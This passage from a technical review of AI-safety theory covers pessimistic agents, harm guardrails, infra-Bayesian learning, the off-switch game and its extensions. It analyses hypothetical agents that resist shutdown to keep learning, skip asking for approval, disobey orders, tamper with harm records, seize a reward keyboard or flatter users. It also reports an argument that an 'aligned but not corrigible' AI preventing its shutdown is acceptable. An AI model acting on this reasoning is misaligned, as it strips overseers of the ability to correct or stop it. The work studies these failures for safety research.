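Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to its average reward. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists and favours arms it expects to pay well. If a single reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so the best arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

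For a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average probability of harm across the posterior, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer the worst-case guardrail at values of α that leave the agent useful.

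Risk also accumulates across actions. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when the threshold was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk together have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Several problems must be solved before the bound can be used in practice. A guardrail would have to approximate the posterior, and the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the approximation underestimates. Searching for a cautious theory before every action also takes a lot of computation, and complete theories of the world are too large to handle. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to do the search and using partial theories, much as people do when they imagine what could go wrong.

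The work is part of the background to "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the harm bound and presents Scientist AI as a possibly safer path than building highly capable agents.

### When no hypothesis is exactly true

Both constructions fail unless the true hypothesis has a nonzero prior. Infra-Bayesianism tries to relax this requirement. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy, 2020) presents it as a way to deal with wrong priors and missing hypotheses. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the same motivation.

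An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unexplained. Suppose a kitchen robot can predict how plates fall but not what people do. One of its hypotheses might be that a person in its way steps aside with a probability between 0.2 and 1. This hypothesis is true as long as the probability stays in that range, even if it changes from day to day or depends on how the robot has behaved.

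The robot judges each action by its lowest expected reward over the range. If pushing ahead is worth 1 when the person steps aside and 0 otherwise, its lowest expected reward is 0.2, the lowest probability in the range that the person steps aside. The robot therefore waits if waiting is worth 0.5.

The robot also has to learn which of its hypotheses are true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) measure how well such an agent learns by its regret, which is the reward that a true hypothesis guarantees minus the reward the agent gets. If the guarantee is 0.5 a round and the agent gets 430 in 1,000 rounds, its regret is 70. Several hypotheses can be true at once, for instance "this arm's average reward is at least 0.6" and "this arm's average reward is at least 0.8". An agent with low regret against both gets an average of about 0.8 or more a round.

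Their learning method resembles a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts fall outside the range that hypothesis allows. Another bettor profits if the forecasts of reward are too high. The market sets its forecasts so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same, so no bettor can keep winning. The forecasts therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis and stop being too optimistic.

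One of their results covers tasks that the agent repeats in episodes of H steps, with S possible states and A actions. After T episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret is at most

H√(S³AT).

The average regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√T, so 100 times as many episodes reduce the bound tenfold, compared with about 4.6-fold under the best earlier result. Learning can still take a very long time. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the bound on average regret reaches 0.1 only after about 40 million episodes, in a task where the guaranteed reward per episode is at most 1.

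The bound also assumes that the agent can start again after a bad episode, but a robot that burns down the kitchen in its first episode may be unable to start a second. The weaker form of realizability also has a drawback, because vague hypotheses guarantee little. For example, the hypothesis that a person steps aside with a probability between 0 and 1 is always true, but it guarantees nothing about the outcome if a robot pushes ahead.

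### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small agent of this kind. Its update rule prevents it from switching from black to red, as the maxmin agent does, when betting on Ellsberg's urn.

An infra-Bayesian agent keeps counting the reward it would have received in possibilities that an observation has ruled out. After it learns that the ball is not yellow, it still counts the prize for yellow, so it bets on black as planned. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object to this kind of dependence on lost payoffs.

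In the main experiment, the agent chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and plans for the worse case. The Bayesian agents use either the correct probability or a badly wrong one. The table shows how much expected reward the median agent lost compared with one that knew which world it was in.

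| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median loss | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well in risky worlds as a Bayesian agent that knew how common those worlds were. In mostly safe worlds, it lost about 100 times as much as the Bayesian agent. Its loss of 39.6 equals the loss from choosing the poorer arm 99 times, at 0.4 each.

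This experiment tests a wrong prior, not a missing hypothesis, because every agent's hypotheses included the possibility of the trap. Aryal and colleagues also restrict their agent to small problems in which actions don't change the state of the world, and they leave larger problems for future work. The agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

### Training on the cases that go worst

The theorems cover ideal agents or small problems, but a worst-case rule can also help during ordinary training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies agents that receive the right reward in training but learn to pursue a proxy, because the two goals usually lead to the same behaviour. In a maze game called Cheese in the Corner, an agent might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

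A few training levels can reveal the difference between going to the corner and looking for the cheese, but an agent that maximises average reward may ignore them. If heading straight for the corner earns 0.02 more than looking for the cheese in 99% of levels, because it saves time, and 1 less in the rest, it gains about 0.01 per level on average. But the largest regret from going to the corner is 1, compared with 0.02 for looking for the cheese, so a minimax-regret agent looks for the cheese.

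In the experiments, an adversary chose training levels on which the agent's estimated regret was high. With one exception, in a game called Keys and Chests, the adversary picked revealing levels more often than random sampling did. In Cheese in the Corner, the agent learned the right goal under every regret-based method when only 1% of the available levels were revealing, and under some methods with fewer. In every game, the regret-based methods worked at some shares of revealing levels where random sampling produced an agent that pursued the proxy.

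This is encouraging evidence for worst-case training, but the method requires a reward that scores the revealing levels correctly. The robot in Lavaland had no such levels in training because its designer had not thought of lava.

### What the caution costs

Designers need a lower limit on the prior probability of the true hypothesis to get a guarantee from Cohen and Hutter's agent or from the harm bound. They can make realizability more plausible by adding hypotheses, but each hypothesis then gets less probability, so the threshold must be stricter. If the slot machine had 20 features instead of 10, there would be about a million equally likely lists, and α would have to be below 0.00000005 for a 95% guarantee. A stricter threshold keeps more theories, so it is more likely that one of them predicts harm from an ordinary action.

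The pessimistic agent shifts some of this burden to its mentor. Its requests to the mentor become rarer in the long run, but Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't limit how many it makes before then. They explain that finite performance guarantees are hard to get in a world with traps, where one mistake can have permanent effects. The guardrail in the slot-machine test had no mentor, so the episode ended if it rejected every arm. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

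Computation limits all three constructions. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple class of models. Finding the theories that the harm guardrail should keep is much harder than approximating the posterior, which is already difficult. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm for repeated tasks is not efficient either, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

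### Which Goodhart failures the guarantees cover

If the true world-model is among those the pessimistic agent keeps, the agent's worst-case estimate of a plan's reward cannot exceed the plan's true expected reward. This removes the average disappointment of regressional Goodhart only for the reward, which may still overstate what people get from the plan. The harm guardrail does not prevent this disappointment, because an action can fall short of its estimated reward without being harmful.

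Both constructions can block extremal failures. The pessimistic agent avoids an extreme state if reaching it would be unprecedented, and the guardrail blocks a dangerous state if at least one of the theories it retains predicts harm there. Neither construction requires the agent to know in advance where its proxy fails.

Causal failures include tampering with the measure. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, that the agent should avoid causing harm and that it should avoid having harm recorded. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the two. A guardrail with a small enough α probably keeps both theories under consideration, so it can block a first attempt to falsify the records if tampering is harmful under the first theory. If an attempt succeeds, the false records become evidence for the second theory.

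Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument, which they call informal, about an agent that might seize the keyboard on which people enter its reward. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try this to find out whether its reward depends on the keyboard or on people's satisfaction. If a pessimistic agent considers both explanations possible, it expects little reward from seizing the keyboard, because doing so would not satisfy anyone.

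Infra-Bayesianism offers the most protection against adversarial failures. Appel and Kosoy's guarantee holds even if an opponent studies everything the agent has done, as long as the opponent stays within the limits that a true hypothesis sets. But they assume the agent can calculate its reward from its actions and observations. If an opponent feeds it false readings, the agent can receive all the reward the theorem guarantees while people get nothing they value.

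Harms with a precedent are harder to exclude. If a chatbot's mentor sometimes flatters users, the chatbot can flatter them too without doing anything unprecedented. A harm guardrail would stop the chatbot only if flattery is harmful under one of the theories the guardrail keeps, and thumbs-up ratings would not suggest such a theory.

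## Why an uncertain agent would ask, and what stops it asking

The pessimistic agent asks its mentor for help because its designers gave it a rule for when to ask. An agent that only maximises expected utility may ask without such a rule, because a person's answer is evidence about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when this motive is strong enough to make a robot let a person switch it off.

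### The off-switch game

The robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's utility to the human, U. If it acts at once, the payoff is U. If it switches itself off, the payoff is 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants what is best for the human, so they share the payoff.

If the human approves exactly the good actions, waiting pays U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so

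E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The proof requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the robot thought the human pressed the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would lie between E[U] and 0, so it could not exceed the larger of the two.

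Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking is better by 8 because Alice can veto a bad booking, which has probability 0.4 and an average utility of −20.

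In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds a more confident Rob, who thinks the utility is between −10 and 90. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but Alice's veto adds only 0.5 to the expected utility.

### When the answer can mislead

Such a small advantage disappears if Alice's answers are slightly unreliable. Rob might mishear her, or she might lie, deceive herself or have a strategic reason to hide what she wants. Suppose that her answer is wrong with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. For the confident Rob, asking is then worth

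0.9(1 − e) × 45 − 0.1e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e.

This equals 40 when e is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. If Rob thinks her answers mislead more often than that, it books without asking. The table gives this threshold for Russell's original Rob and for an even more confident one.

| Rob's range for Alice's utility | Value of booking | Value of asking if answers are reliable | Error rate above which Rob doesn't ask |
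|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

Rob will stop asking if it is confident enough, however small the error rate is. Designers could try to make Rob assume that people never mislead it, but Neth expects such an agent to do badly at tasks that require an accurate understanding of human psychology, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy.

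Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already allowed for human error by using the Boltzmann model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, a robot might think an action has a 75% chance of being worth 2 and a 25% chance of being worth −2, while not acting is worth 0. Acting is then worth 1 on average. If the human judges correctly with probability p, deferring to them is worth 2 × (0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)) = 2p − 0.5, which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.75. So when the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only to someone who is right more often than it would be alone. With the model's β parameter set to 1, the human is right 88% of the time here, so the robot defers. If the stakes were ten times smaller, the same human would be right 55% of the time, and the robot would act.

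For a robot whose belief about U is normal with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′(U) is how quickly the human's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the human is discerning. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random. The second term should outweigh the first in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

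Designers could strengthen the robot's motive to wait by making it less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In the calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, people got the most from the robot when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced that benefit more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### Learning is not the same as deferring

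The argument for waiting resembles a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. It says that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. If x stands for what the agent might learn and f for the options it can choose from, then

Σ P(x) × max E[f | x] ≥ max E[f],

where the sum covers every possible x and each maximum covers every option f. The proof is short. After learning x, the agent can still choose the option that looked best beforehand, so its best option is worth at least as much as that one. Averaging over x gives the inequality.

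Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by conditionalization and then choose the best option. It also assumes that learning costs nothing and leaves the agent's options and utilities unchanged. Neth notes that a question can violate the last condition, because Rob's proposal might change what Alice wants.

The confident Rob won't defer to Alice if her answers mislead it 2% of the time, even though it still satisfies all of Good's assumptions. Deferring is worth 40.5 − 0.82 = 39.68, less than the 40 from booking at once. Rob has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but it would book even if she said no. It would then think that she probably dislikes the hotel, but there would still be a 15.5% chance that she likes it, and 0.155 × 45 is more than 0.845 × 5.

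The theorem applies when Rob is free to use the answer as it sees fit. Deferring in the off-switch game removes that freedom, because the robot has to abide by a refusal. An agent can therefore want to learn from people without wanting to obey them.

### Agents that refuse free information

Some agents would rather not hear the answer. Neth's first example is an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as in the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory. To evaluate an option, this agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might use the square of that chance.

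Suppose a plan is worth 10 if people want it and −10 if they don't, while doing nothing is worth 0. The agent can ask a question first without reducing any of these values. There is a 10% chance of a favourable answer, after which it would be 90% likely that people want the plan. After any other answer, it would be certain that they don't.

If the answer were favourable, the cautious agent would value the plan at −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2 and carry it out. Before asking, however, it sees a 1% chance that a favourable answer will mislead it into losing 10, a 90% chance of 0 and a 9% chance of gaining 10. It values this prospect at −10 + 0.99² × 10 + 0.09² × 10, or about −0.12, so the small risk of being misled is enough to stop it asking. An expected-utility maximiser would value the same question at 0.8.

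Agents with imprecise probabilities can also avoid information. The maxmin agent betting on Ellsberg's urn would pay not to learn that the ball isn't yellow, because the news would make it abandon its plan.

Neth's third case is an agent that doubts its own updating. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and any physical system can malfunction, so a sophisticated agent should not be certain that it will update correctly. Suppose Alice's answers are perfectly reliable, but the confident Rob thinks it has a 2% chance of doing the opposite of what her answer supports. Asking is again worth 39.68, so Rob books without asking her.

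None of these attitudes would stop an agent from deferring in the original game, provided the human's decision takes effect automatically. Since max(U, 0) is at least as high as both U and 0 for every value of U, not just on average, waiting is safe whatever the agent's attitude to risk or ambiguity. Information aversion becomes a problem when the answer may be wrong or the agent has to act on it correctly.

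### Why the prior matters again

Neth accepts that Rob shouldn't defer to misleading answers if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't specify the right reward function, and they may find it just as hard to specify the right prior. If Rob is overconfident about a plan that stops climate change and permanently turns the sky orange, Rob may carry it out without asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) starts from the same concern, that an AI system should accept redirection even if its first version contains errors.

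A bad prior can also make a robot uncorrectable even when the human never makes a mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) describes a robot and a human who take turns adding blocks to a structure that could become either of two shapes. At one point, the first shape requires the human to put a block on the side, while the second can be built equally well with a block on the side or the top. The robot therefore treats a block on the side as twice as likely if the human wants the first shape as it would be if the human wants the second.

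If the robot initially gives the first shape a 30% probability, a block on the side raises that to only 46%, so the robot completes the second shape. It would also have completed the second shape after a block on top. Whenever the prior for the second shape is above two thirds, the human can do nothing at that point to get the first shape built.

Lazarski and Fisac address this by changing the observation model. Their robot assumes that the human knows it is watching and chooses blocks partly to inform it. A block on the side is then strong evidence for the first shape, because someone who wanted the second could have made that clear with a block on top. They prove that this assumption lets the robot identify the goal in one step for a class of tasks in which each goal has its own distinguishing action. Other researchers have worried that such a robot depends more heavily on how people really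 behave. Lazarski and Fisac reply that it gives people more control even if its model is inaccurate, because it responds more strongly to what they do.

### When disobedience helps

Suppose someone prefers one route to work but orders the other by mistake one time in ten. After nine orders for the first route, a robot that hears an order for the second should treat it as a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that a robot that infers a person's preferences from a series of orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, if its model is correct. Always obeying is optimal only if the person always gives the best order.

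In simulations, the robot disobeyed more often as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the person made more mistakes, the robot eventually gained more by disobeying, but it took longer to reach that gain because the orders were less informative.

These gains depend on the robot's model including the features people might care about. When the model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, an order to protect beauty would look like a mistake to a robot whose model has no feature for beauty. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it would have with the right model, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

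Milli and colleagues also give the robot a way to notice that features are missing. Their simulated robot used the maximum-likelihood estimate, the set of preferences that makes the orders most probable, without any prior. Such a robot should obey a person's first order if some possible set of preferences would make that order the best choice. The robot can obey for a trial period and check, for each order, whether it would have chosen the same action if that order had been its only evidence. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this test improved results when features were missing and did no lasting harm when none were. They don't know of a similarly simple test for a Bayesian robot, because its prior can justify disobeying a first order.

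### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant with private information and finds that the assistant can be right to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational and wants the same thing.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version or the new one, and only it knows which. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. The table gives the payoff for running it.

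| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

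The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows from the question that the code is modern, so she agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, which is the highest possible. To get that average, the assistant has to take away her chance to stop the legacy code, even though that code fails on version 2.0.

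Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always asks when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues show that letting it share only some of its observations can make it defer less often than if it couldn't communicate at all.

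The assistant skips the question only when this raises the shared payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything the human wants. In that case, the assistant is avoiding shutdown for the sake of a proxy. They leave open how often this happens in practice.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) approaches this game differently, giving the assistant a small set of separate utilities designed to make it accept correction. Its deference therefore does not have to come from uncertainty about a single goal.

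### The cost of asking

In both the off-switch game and Garber and colleagues' version of it, asking carries no penalty and the game ends after one decision. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines what happens without these assumptions. If answering takes up Alice's time, the confident Rob stops asking once that time is worth more than half a point to her, while Russell's original Rob would ask as long as it was worth less than 8.

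An agent that has been switched off also can't learn or help later. Suppose Rob expects to give Alice another F points of help in future, and a refusal would switch it off for good. A fully rational Alice would consider this loss before refusing. But if she judges only the hotel, asking is worth 40.5 + 0.9F to the confident Rob and booking is worth 40 + F. Rob therefore books without asking when F is above 5, and its incentive to avoid asking grows with F.

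Some developers penalize questions during training. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) rewards an assistant for accuracy and penalizes it for each question and each word. If the penalty per question is 0.2, an assistant that already has an 85% chance of being right answers without asking, because asking can raise its accuracy by at most 0.15. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) instead adds a reward for questions that provide information about what the user wants. This encourages asking, but information is itself a proxy for help, since a question can reveal a lot about a user without improving the result.

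### Assistants trained to stay uncertain

For years, researchers could solve these games only in tiny worlds. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft when it didn't know which house they wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant planned using a neural network's predictions of which block the person wanted in each position and what the person would do next.

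With a simulated person, the uncertain assistant built about a quarter of each house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Human participants rated the uncertain assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. When participants broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the uncertain assistant often removed the other wrong blocks.

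This is good evidence that an agent with a learned belief about people's goals can use their corrections, but the conditions were favourable. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, and the reward counted exactly the blocks the person wanted. The assistant also had no off switch to disable. In one experiment with a different training method, the researchers rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building.

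*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* extends the theory to language-model assistants, which face a much less well-defined set of goals. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the reasoning of the off-switch game more directly. Its assistant lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then considers how the user would answer a question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the downside of asking.

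On simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, the new assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked five times as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, the new assistant asked less often when users could correct its answer afterwards, which makes sense if mistakes are easy to undo.

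Language models played the users in these tests, so real people may be harder to predict. The comparison with ordinary reasoning models is still informative, because they faced the same simulated users on the factual questions. These models generally asked users fewer questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had them reason for longer. The extra reasoning seemed to go into composing a better answer rather than checking whether they had understood the request.

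## When the agent has learned all it can

An agent that asks people questions only to learn what they want has less reason to ask as it learns more. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the agent expects that no answer will change its choice, it gains nothing by asking or by letting people stop it, so it takes the action that is best according to its posterior.

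Suppose Rob's belief about a hotel's value to Alice is normally distributed, with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 30. Alice then makes some remarks about the hotel, which average 10. Rob treats each remark as a measurement with independent noise, also with a standard deviation of 30. The hotel is really worth −20, but Rob doesn't know that politeness makes her remarks 30 points too favourable. The table shows what Rob expects to gain by letting Alice veto the booking, if he thinks she would veto it only when it was bad for her.

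| Remarks heard | Rob's estimate | Standard deviation of his belief | Expected gain from asking | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 7.6 | −20 |
| 8 | 10 | 10 | 0.83 | −20 |
| 24 | 10 | 6 | 0.12 | −20 |
| 99 | 10 | 3 | 0.0003 | −20 |

After 24 remarks, if a question would use more than 0.12 points' worth of Alice's time, Rob books without asking, even though her veto would have saved her 20 points.

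If Alice's remarks had been sincere, Rob would have lost interest in asking just as quickly, but the hotel would actually have been worth 10 and she would have had little reason to complain. Rob's evidence is the same in both cases. The harm comes from his observation model, which was wrong from the start.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) gives an example with a larger error of this kind. An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. It asks, learns that it is red, and makes red paperclips. The AI was never unsure whether to make paperclips, so it had no reason to ask a question that could have corrected that part of its goal.

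### Staying switched on to learn

An agent that expects to finish learning may resist being switched off long before it does. Suppose an agent considers three goals equally likely. It would score 100 by pursuing the true goal and 0 by pursuing either of the others, while people acting without it would score 60. When it starts on the first goal, someone reaches for the off switch, and the agent concludes that the first goal is wrong. Guessing between the other two would score 50 on average, and shutting down would leave people to score 60. But the agent could score 100 by refusing to shut down and finding out which goal is true.

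*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds the same motive in an off-switch game with 100 rounds. The robot can take one of two actions, worth −1 and 1 per round, but doesn't know which is which. If it proposes the bad action and the human tells it to switch off, it does better to sit idle for a round instead and then propose the other action, which could earn 99 points. The problem goes away if the human can also say "wait", because the robot can then infer from an order to switch off that the other action isn't worth taking either.

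Stuart Russell replied to Astral Codex Ten that staying switched on to observe is itself an action. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, so it should let people decide unless it is certain that staying on is harmless. People who switch an AI off may also repair it and start it again. If the original would score 100 and the repaired version 98, the original gains only 2 points by resisting, and a small risk of harm would outweigh that. However, the AI judges the repaired version by its own hypotheses about the right goal, so it will count the repair as a loss if it expects the repaired version to have a goal that none of those hypotheses includes.

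### Being uncertain and having something to learn

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (michaelcohen, 2023) argues that people who expect an uncertain agent to be cautious are really thinking of an agent that expects to learn. The post measures uncertainty by entropy, which is one bit when two hypotheses are equally likely, and expected information gain by the average KL divergence between the agent's future beliefs and its present ones.

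Suppose an agent gives even odds to two hypotheses that predict exactly the same human behaviour. It has one bit of uncertainty but expects to learn nothing by asking, so it maximises its mixture of the two as if that were a known goal. Another agent, 99% sure of one hypothesis, has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty, but it can still learn by asking because a reliable answer would settle the question.

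There is also a limit to how much an agent can learn about a fixed goal. An agent with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses has 10 bits of uncertainty, so it can't expect to gain more than 10 bits of information about them, however many observations it makes. The expected gain per observation must therefore approach zero. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves a related result, that the probability of exploring tends to zero for an agent that explores according to how much information it expects to gain.

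An agent may stop learning even earlier if it must give up reward to learn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Orseau's "good enough effect", in which a Bayesian agent decides that the expected gain from more exploration is too small to justify it, even in some environments where a better strategy exists.

If people's behaviour cannot identify their values, some of the agent's uncertainty will never go away, but the agent may still stop deferring to them. Suppose an action is worth 20 under one hypothesis and −10 under another, and both are equally likely. Acting is worth 5 on average. Asking first is worth 10 if people approve the action only when it is good. But if both hypotheses predict the same behaviour, people approve equally often under each, say 70% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, so the agent acts without asking, with an even chance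 of doing harm.

An agent with permanent uncertainty of this kind therefore optimises a fixed mixture of its hypotheses instead of deferring to people. Asking people helps only if their answers depend on which hypothesis is true, and then the agent can learn from those answers until it no longer needs them. If designers made the agent believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about human values, it would stay uncertain but have no reason to defer.

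Rob still has a reason to ask if each trip brings new uncertainty. Suppose the value of a hotel to Alice also varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 10, for reasons only she knows. Even if Rob is certain that the average is 10, asking is worth 0.83 points on every trip. He will keep asking as long as the penalty for a question is smaller than that. Alice's vetoes can then also protect her from his mistake about her politeness.

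### An error the robot does not consider

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* shows how a robot can be uncertain about people's values and still ignore an order to shut down. In Carey's altered off-switch games, only the human knows whether a parameter θ is 0 or 1, and the robot considers both equally likely. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1, and shutting down is worth 0. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function contains a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

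The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human says and whatever it learns about θ. When θ is 1, which happens in 5% of cases, people lose 50. That is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. The best possible result is 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9 to the average, which is too little to make up for the loss. Giving the robot the option to shut down doesn't help, because it values shutting down at 0.

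The theorems about deference assume that the robot's posterior over θ is correct. Carey points out that a robot with the wrong reward function will misread the human's orders, so its posterior need not approach the truth. An error in the prior or the discount rate could cause similar failures. These games use invented payoffs and error rates, so they show that such failures are possible but not how common they would be.

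The robot also gives the sign error a probability of zero, and raising that probability slightly can make it obey. Suppose it gives the error a probability of 1%, and people order a shutdown when the risky action would do harm but make the wrong choice one time in 200. An order to shut down then raises the probability that the action is worth −50 from 0.5% to 50%, and the robot obeys. If it gave the error a probability of only 0.1%, the order would raise the probability that the action is worth −50 to about 9%, and the robot would carry on.

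A trial period of obedience, like the one Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting missing features, would not catch every error either. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. During the trial, it seems to predict the human's orders perfectly because both actions look the same to it. When it later acts for itself, it always performs the bad action, so if the good action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

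### Whether the problem counts against uncertainty

One defence of uncertainty about goals attributes failures to the prior. Suppose the true goal is among the agent's hypotheses, and the agent refuses to shut down because it expects to do better than people under every hypothesis. If it is right, shutting it down would be bad by people's own standards. Otherwise, it has a false belief, which can ruin almost any design. On this view, the problem is how to give the agent a good prior and accurate beliefs. That may still be hard, especially if competition leads developers to favour systems that act effectively over those that form beliefs carefully.

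Rohin Shah takes a similar position in the comments on michaelcohen's post. He doubts that designers can guarantee either a correct observation model or a hypothesis class that includes the truth. But if they could guarantee both, he thinks maximising expected utility would be fine, even though the AI would prevent people from shutting it down. He calls such an AI "aligned but not corrigible", where corrigible means open to correction.

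Critics can accept this defence and still think it gives up the main benefit they wanted from deference. They hoped that an AI open to correction would protect people from a learning rule that gives the wrong answer even with unlimited data. If the agent stops deferring once it has learned all it can, designers need a rule that gives the right answer at that point, and many researchers consider such a rule very difficult to design.

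The outlook is better if that limit is far away, or if research on human psychology can improve the rule as fast as AI advances. But designers with a good enough rule could also use it to learn people's values first, and inspect the result before giving it to a powerful agent.

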